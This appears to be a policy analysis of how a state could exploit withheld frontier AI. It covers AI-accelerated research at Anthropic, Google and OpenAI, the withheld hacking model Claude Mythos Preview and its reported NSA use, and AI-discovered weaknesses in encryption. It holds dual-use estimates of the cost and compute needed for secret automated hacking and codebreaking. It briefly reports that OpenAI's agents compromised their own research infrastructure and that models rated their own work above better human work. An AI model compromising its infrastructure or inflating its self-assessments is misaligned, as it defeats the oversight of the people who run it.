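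METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability as of April, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought that AI's help to researchers was noticeable but probably too small to accelerate progress by much. Todd was writing in the spring, before most of the growth in agent use that OpenAI measured.

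Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

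Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The rise is so steep that it probably reflects a real change, but whether Claude "led" a piece of work is largely a matter of the rater's judgement.

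METR's estimate is the best published so far, but readers cannot check most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs about methods could speed up a competitor, one well-informed employee could give away much of the advantage from a hidden research programme.

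The assessment also shows how hard such an advantage would be to measure from outside. METR's staff worked inside a cooperative company for eleven weeks and still could not rule out a speedup factor of either 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence service watching a secret laboratory could see that it used electricity, but could hardly tell whether research inside was running at the normal pace or at twice that. Research is one of the easiest uses of a hidden model to conceal, at least until its results appear elsewhere.

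### Google's steady curve and Epoch AI's test

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

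Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect appeared only in the latest models, or if "major factor" meant that AI now does a lot of the work people used to do, but the overall pace hasn't changed. An index measured over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, especially from an executive whose company sells models. In May, Demis Hassabis, speaking as DeepMind's chief executive, had told Axios that all the leading labs were focused on self-improvement but that systems were not yet getting better on their own (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

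Google and Anthropic may differ in how they do research. Anthropic's staff might use agents more heavily, or Google's research might depend more on large experiments that faster coding can't shorten. The companies also built their indexes separately, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

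Poor judgement may be holding the agents back. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, graded the results by hand and published them in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of its models to rate how much research they lead.

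Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those in the loop. Anthropic ran a more relevant test, in which it took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked Claude to choose the next step. According to The Next Web, Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An assistant that chooses well 64% of the time is useful if someone reviews its choices. Without review, it would get ten such decisions in a row right about once in 87 attempts, assuming that each decision is independent and that it never notices a mistake.

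### What the speed-up is worth when others obey

The advantage from faster research depends on what rivals are doing. A state that starts level with its rival and works 1.82 times as fast, as in the example above, makes 21.8 months of normal progress in 12 months. A rival working at the normal pace makes 12 months of progress, so the state gains a lead of 9.8 months. If an agreement has stopped the rival's research, the lead is 21.8 months.

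| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed-up | Months gained in a year on a rival at normal pace | Months gained in a year on a stopped rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.50 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.82 | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| 80% | 10 | 3.57 | 30.9 | 42.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.26 | 51.2 | 63.2 |

When others comply with a training limit, the yearly gain in every row therefore rises by 12 months. A cheat gains more from breaking the limit as others comply more fully. A voluntary pause has the same effect, because companies that stopped their research to make it safer would be in the position of the stopped rival.

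A release ban, by contrast, lets everyone's research continue. Each side can use its best model internally, so a state gains only the difference between its own speed-up and its rival's. If the state's research speeds up by a factor of 1.82 and the rival's by 1.5, the state gains less than four months of progress on its rival in a year. If both have equally good models, it gains nothing. A ban might even speed up research in the states that obey it, since they can run experiments on chips they no longer need for serving customers.

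OpenAI's data show how readily a company can move chips from one model to another. On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, Astra-class models received 59.2% less computing in the research workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

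These calculations assume that a violating state has as much computing power for research as before, which it probably would not. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold. If ordinary research slows by the same factor, the 21.8 months of progress per year would fall to 3.6. The state would still gain 3.6 months a year on a rival that had stopped, but it would lose 8.4 months a year to one working normally. If a second tenfold cut slowed research sixfold again, a year of secret research would produce about 18 days of normal progress.

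Such a lead would not last long after discovery. If the rival left the agreement, resumed using all its chips and sped up by the same factor of 1.82, while the violating state continued in secret at its reduced pace, the rival would close a 3.6-month gap in about ten weeks. The violator's best hope is to stay hidden for several years, or to use its lead for something that cannot be undone, such as a cyberattack or a new weapon.

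### Whether the loop could run away

All of this assumes a constant speed-up. If each model made the next one arrive sooner, even a small secret project might advance very quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examines what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. A hidden project that could not buy more chips without drawing attention would be in a similar position.

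Better software lets the same chips do more, so doubling its efficiency is like doubling the number of automated researchers. But good ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about 4.2 months and the one after that takes 3. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than two years, so in practice some limit would have to stop them. If *r* is 0.5, progress slows, with the doublings taking six months, then 12, then 24.

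Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 was quite plausible given the historical evidence. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

The AI Futures Project told a similar story in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps one of its best models from the public to concentrate on research. It later runs 200,000 copies of an expert coder, but bottlenecks limit the speedup in its algorithmic progress to fourfold. A few months after that, OpenBrain uses a better model to make a year of such progress every week. In December 2025 the project published a new forecasting model that predicted full automation of coding several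 years later than before, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before then.

OpenAI's chief scientist has more direct access to the evidence than any of these forecasters. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that, based on internal results, he has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He says OpenAI is directing its research towards that goal because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also thinks no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do what people would consider right) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

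But Pachocki also gives one of the better arguments against a runaway on a small cluster. He thinks new algorithms are largely discovered on the way to larger computers, and says that significant algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing. If so, a secret lab with a thousand chips might have plenty of automated researchers but few important discoveries for them to make. Statistical work on this has been inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data from leading AI companies. Researchers could easily replace computing in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

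Safety concerns could also slow the loop. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A secret state project might save time by skipping such pauses, but its small staff would then depend on thousands of agents they had less reason to trust.

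So far the data favour a real but limited speed-up. METR estimates that research at Anthropic is going about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, while Google's index shows no comparable increase. The runaway Eth and Davidson describe needs AI to do essentially all of the research, and people still intervene in most of OpenAI's longer tasks and in nearly nine-tenths of Google's code changes. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and a single doubling is consistent with either the start of a runaway or progress towards a plateau. Today's speed-up would not make up for the missing computing power if a state had a hidden cluster of only 1,000 chips, but it would be worth much more to a state that had hidden 100,000.

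## Claude Mythos Preview: a withheld model in government hands

A model that can break into computers is useful to a state as soon as it works, whereas a research lead can take years to affect rivals. In 2026 Anthropic built such a model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged it too dangerous to sell to the public and shared it with selected organisations, including American intelligence agencies. This is probably the closest case so far to a state using a frontier model that its rivals lack.

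### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of *zero-days*, software flaws unknown to the people who could repair them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to crash a machine or take control of it.

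Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes its hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A state that secretly trained a general-purpose model might therefore get a cyberweapon without intending to.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were supposed to find and repair flaws before other developers' models caught up. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on 2 June, extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. By October Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified.

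This was a limited release of a model that everyone had heard of, so Mythos Preview was withheld but not hidden.

### What the model could do

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the best model the company had on sale. They gave both models the same set of flaws, which the makers of the Firefox browser had already repaired. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test used a stand-in for part of the browser without all of its defences, so success did not show that an exploit would work on an ordinary user's computer.

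In a broader test, the team ran each model on about 7,000 places where outside data enters open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. That is a low success rate, but each attempt costs little. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The worst, which was 27 years old, let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over.

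The model also reduced the need for expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

An independent evaluation broadly supports the company's figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos Preview expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to gain full control, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In a later test by the institute, a newer version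 of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

Nobody was defending these practice networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a full-length attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each successful takeover of a practice network cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in the treaty example produced 250,000 tokens a second. If Mythos Preview were the size assumed there, and input tokens took as much computing as output tokens, that cluster could make about 216 full-length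 attempts a day. At that rate, a shortage of chips would not be the main obstacle to a secret hacking programme.

### What American agencies did with it

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect American government networks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April, cited two sources who said the agency was already using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then trying to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

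Axios reported in April that CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, had no access to the model. CISA reportedly gained access around the second week of June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*), and by July it was reportedly using the model to scan government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). The spy agency was about two months ahead of the agency that protects civilian networks. The administration had also spent a year shrinking CISA, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a preference for attack over defence.

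Old hardware was one reason the NSA kept using Mythos Preview. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the government's classified networks lacked, while Mythos Preview could also run on the previous generation. Because of the shortage, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model, according to a New York Times article carried in May by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A violating state with ageing or smuggled chips would also benefit from a model that doesn't need the newest hardware.

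Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, and it identified certain flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

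The defence editor of The Economist also cited a US official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) recounts that the work was a *red-team* exercise on internal networks, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can repair it. That doesn't by itself contradict Warner, since a red team may well break in. The disagreement is over whether the model entered the systems or only found weak points in them.

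None of these accounts gives the number of systems, the severity of the flaws or the access the testers started with. The starting access matters a great deal because the agencies keep their classified networks off the public internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to reach one. The test is decent evidence that highly protected systems contain flaws a model can find quickly, but weak evidence that an enemy could have got in.

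### The reports of offensive use

The claim that Anthropic's staff help the NSA with hacking abroad comes from an early June Financial Times article, which Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) summarises. People familiar with the arrangement said about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping it use and customise the model. These sources expected the model to be useful for entering the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting any active operation.

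Others repeated the claim with more certainty than the original sources, which had described an expectation. Later in June, Goldstein (2026) wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the engineers were there "to conduct offensive AI cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran". TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* is more careful. It says the NSA first ran the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses.

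In August the New York Times published its own account, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. One recently departed senior official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

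The NSA itself has said much less. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models", but did not say which ones the agency uses, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discussed the model's offensive abilities with US officials | Anthropic | On the record |
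| The NSA uses the model | Unnamed sources in several outlets | Well supported, though the NSA has not confirmed it |
| The model found flaws in classified systems within hours | An unnamed official, via Finley | Plausible, with no details published |
| It broke into almost all of them | Senator Warner, citing General Rudd | Disputed by unnamed officials |
| Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | Unnamed sources, via Tom's Hardware | One original report |
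| The NSA uses it to look for weaknesses in foreign networks | Unnamed officials, via The Philadelphia Inquirer | Consistent with the earlier Financial Times report |
| The NSA has used it in a live attack | Nobody | Unknown |

### How a stock of flaws becomes power

A state that knows of a zero-day can break into computers even if their owners have installed every available update. It can read messages inside a ministry or a telephone company, or hide inside a power grid or a water system and prepare to shut it down in a crisis. Chinese hackers entered American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The New York Times reported concern that models like Mythos would let China do the same on a larger scale.

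A state can lose the use of a software flaw at any time. The software's makers may find and fix it, a routine update may remove it by accident, or another country may discover it and expose it through careless use. A state that wants dependable access therefore needs a large stock of flaws and a steady supply of replacements.

Suppose that a fixed share of the stock becomes useless each month, and that each flaw becomes useless independently of the others. The shares in this table are invented, but they show how strongly the value of a stock depends on how hard other people are looking for flaws.

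| Share lost each month | Left from a stock of 1,000 after a year | New flaws needed each month to stay at 1,000 | Chance that an operation relying on three flaws still works after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 540 | 50 | 40% |
| 15% | 142 | 150 | 5% |
| 30% | 14 | 300 | 0.2% |

Before Mythos, finding and exploiting such flaws depended mostly on a small number of skilled people. A model that finds thousands of flaws removes that limit for its holder, but defenders who have the same model can find the flaws too. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports the programmer Drew Breunig's conclusion from the AI Security Institute's results that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. This rule assumes that both sides can buy similar models. Extra spending might not be enough against a hidden model that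 finds flaws no public model can.

Repairs have been slow so far. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws it had found. On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found over ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic has professionals check each severe flaw before reporting it, to avoid overwhelming volunteer programmers with false alarms. An attacker doesn't have to work through this backlog, because it can pick the few flaws that suit its targets.

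Finding flaws is only part of an operation, though. The attacker also has to know which computers matter, what software they run and how to reach them. It can't learn how a foreign missile command arranges its network from public code, so it needs spies, intercepted messages or time to explore the network after a first break-in.

A state also needs people to decide what to do. Kosiba said humans would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of models complies with the law. A less scrupulous government could skip the legal checks, but it would still want someone to judge whether a break-in might start a war. The need for operators to do the hacking is shrinking, since Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a practice attack without help.

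Using a flaw also risks exposing it. A victim who notices the intrusion can work out how the attacker got in and tell the software's makers, whose fix then protects every other target that installs it. A state with a large stock of flaws can take this risk more often, but a sudden run of unexplained break-ins would suggest that someone had a new tool. The British faced the same dilemma with Ultra, their codebreaking effort in the Second World War, because acting on decoded messages could reveal that they had broken the codes.

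The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The comparison is more apt for the possible damage than for how long the capabilities last. A nuclear warhead still works after the enemy learns of it, and its owner usually wants the enemy to know, but a zero-day loses most of its value once the enemy can identify it.

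### How long the lead lasted

Security experts disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding its data. In June, more than 100 security experts and executives told the government that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

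Treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills resolves part of the disagreement. Released models were already good at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had discovered about 500 zero-days in open-source software, and Carlini and colleagues say it found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They also advised defenders without access to Mythos to start with the models already on sale. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits, where it succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a much smaller gap on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

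The lead over OpenAI was short. On the day of the announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison. The Decoder noted that the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts.

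The newer version of Mythos Preview then did better, succeeding in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten in the same round. With so few attempts, luck could explain the gap, though only Mythos solved the second simulation. There are no comparable figures for GPT-5.5 on the Firefox test, so Anthropic may have kept its lead in writing exploits for longer. Carlini and colleagues had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before the announcement. Counting that month, Anthropic was alone at this level for less than two months, at least by the institute's measures.

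China was further behind; American experts told the New York Times that Chinese models trailed by perhaps six months or less. If so, the United States had up to about six months in which it could use such a model against China before China could respond with a similar one. By August several American developers had similar models, so the NSA no longer depended on Anthropic alone, but this did not shorten the country's lead over its rivals.

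### If nobody had announced it

If a government had trained Mythos Preview in its own laboratory and told no one, the software flaws it found would have gone unfixed for longer. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to the software's makers and normally publishes the details within 135 days. Whenever the NSA found a flaw that Anthropic or a partner had also found, someone was already working to fix it. A government that kept the model secret would report nothing, and the makers would keep looking for flaws at their old pace.

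If Mythos had been kept secret, its targets would also have had no warning. After the announcement, the AI Security Institute urged organisations to install updates promptly and keep better logs. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform the threat within months. Foreign governments could read both warnings. A government that had never heard of Mythos would have had less reason to re-examine its networks or to suspect AI when something went wrong.

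A state that owns its model can also remove every safeguard without asking permission, and no supplier can take the model away. The NSA's contract for Mythos Preview was to bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data. When a government directive restricted the successor, Mythos 5, in June, some of the agency's analysts lost access to it.

Secrecy would have deprived the state of much of the model's defensive value. Glasswing's partners found ten thousand serious flaws in software that American banks, hospitals and power companies run on. A state with a secret model could scan its own ministries' systems, but to help private companies it would have to tell outsiders about the model, or at least report so many flaws that they might suspect it existed. Fixing a flaw in a common operating system would also fix it for the state's enemies. The state would lose influence too, because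 a hidden lead gives rivals no reason to negotiate. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said that Chinese officials, who won't discuss nuclear arms control, appeared more interested in talks on AI because they saw a gap that might favour the United States.

Staying silent about the model would have done little to prolong the monopoly, because OpenAI's model was nearly finished before Anthropic said anything in public, and Chinese developers were working on their own. But a state could have done lasting harm in even a few months, because fixing a flaw does not remove an intruder who is already inside. If it had spent those months secretly breaking into the computer systems of power grids and ministries, it might have kept some of that access long after its rivals had equally good models.

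If everyone else obeyed a training limit, those rival models would never be built, but defenders would still have the models that existed when the agreement began. If those were as good as Opus 4.6, defenders could use them to find many of the same flaws, but someone would have to pay to run them and someone else would have to install the repairs.

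## Secret codebreaking: the encryption findings of 2026 and Ultra in the Second World War

A flaw in the mathematics of encryption would expose every program that relies on that encryption, whereas a zero-day affects one program, whose makers can repair it. A state could exploit such a flaw by decoding copied messages, without needing access to the computers that sent them. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses of this kind while testing models they had not released.

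### Two families of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a key even though someone may be eavesdropping. They do this with *public-key cryptography*, which depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a payment order comes from its supposed sender, rely on the same kind of calculation.

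Most systems now in use rely on one of two such calculations. In RSA, the easy step is multiplying two prime numbers. Anyone can work out that 61 times 53 is 3,233, but nobody knows how to split a well-chosen 600-digit number into its two prime factors in a reasonable time. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts at a known point on a curve and jumps along it a secret number of times by a fixed rule. An eavesdropper can see where it lands but can't feasibly work out how many jumps it made. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could solve both problems quickly, though nobody has built one. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes these systems as "quantum-vulnerable" and sets out how the United States will replace them.

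The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In the most common design, the secret is a list of numbers. Its owner publishes many sums calculated from that list, each with a small random error added. School algebra could recover the secret from exact sums, but no practical method is known for recovering it from sums with errors, even with a quantum computer. The American standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use *structured* lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the calculations faster. Most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

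### What Anthropic published on 30 November

Unreleased Claude models found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some structured-lattice problems. Anthropic sent the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The cryptographers, writing as the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their verdict the same day.

The attack runs in *quasi-polynomial* time. If *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks stays fixed, the number of steps grows roughly like

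*n*^(*c* log₂ *n*),

where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1, a block of size 256 would take 2^64 steps and a block of size 1,024 would take 2^100. An attack whose cost doubled each time *n* rose by one would go from 2^256 to 2^1024. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The attack is useless, though, at the sizes people use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks of size 256, not by using larger blocks, so the new shortcut doesn't apply to the way they scale. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers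 on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets American civilian encryption standards, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. That confidence rests on a judgement of how much computation an attack would take, not on a proof that the standards are safe. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and recommends combining two systems built on different mathematics, so an eavesdropper would have to break both.

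An earlier result shows how cheap such research can be. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by Claude Mythos Preview that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed lattice signature scheme that no production system uses. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, working with a researcher who did not specialize in lattices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. At the prices Anthropic charged Glasswing participants, $100,000 buys between 0.8 billion and 4 billion tokens. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in the treaty example could process that many in one to five hours, though agents that must wait for each other's results would take longer.

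### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the civilian cyber agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a separate joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agency's advisory as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

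Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the attack works but is so expensive that only a rich state could use it, and only on a few chosen messages.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI came forward as the companies behind the discoveries. They said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

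They also did not name the systems affected or say whether both companies had found the same weakness. The NSA told operators which algorithms to look for, and from these Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind most websites use, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

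Garrett (2026) cautions in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA normally recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it doesn't recommend isn't necessarily insecure. The elliptic-curve theory is plausible but unconfirmed, and much of the public case for it goes back to the same NSA document. There is even less agreement about RSA. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, believes it is not.

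Wang also suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for more than a decade and kept quiet to exploit it. The evidence is that in 2015 the agency left 256-bit curves off the list of algorithms it approved for top-secret information. But it would have done the same if it had only wanted a wider margin of safety. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. If it did, someone has already carried out the secret codebreaking discussed below, without a frontier model.

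### If a violating state had found the weakness alone

Suppose a hidden model had found a serious weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography and nobody else knew. The state could have copied messages from cables and satellites, as intelligence agencies already do, and decoded the ones it wanted. Neither the sender nor the recipient would have noticed, because the decoding would have happened entirely on the state's own computers. A break-in using a zero-day, by contrast, can leave traces on the victim's machine.

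A new method would also let the state read any encrypted information it had collected in earlier years. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting such information in the hope of reading it later.

How much a state could read depends on how far the discovery reduces the computation needed for an attack. Cryptographers measure this computation in *bits of security*. A system with *b* bits of security takes about 2^*b* steps to break. A sound 256-bit curve has 128 bits of security, because the number of steps in the best public method is about the square root of the number of possible secrets. The table gives the time needed to recover one key if each chip performs ten billion steps a second, an optimistic round figure.

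| Bits of security left | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10^18 years | 10^16 years |
| 80 | 3,800 years | 38 years |
| 70 | 3.7 years | 14 days |
| 64 | 21 days | 5 hours |
| 50 | 2 minutes | 1 second |

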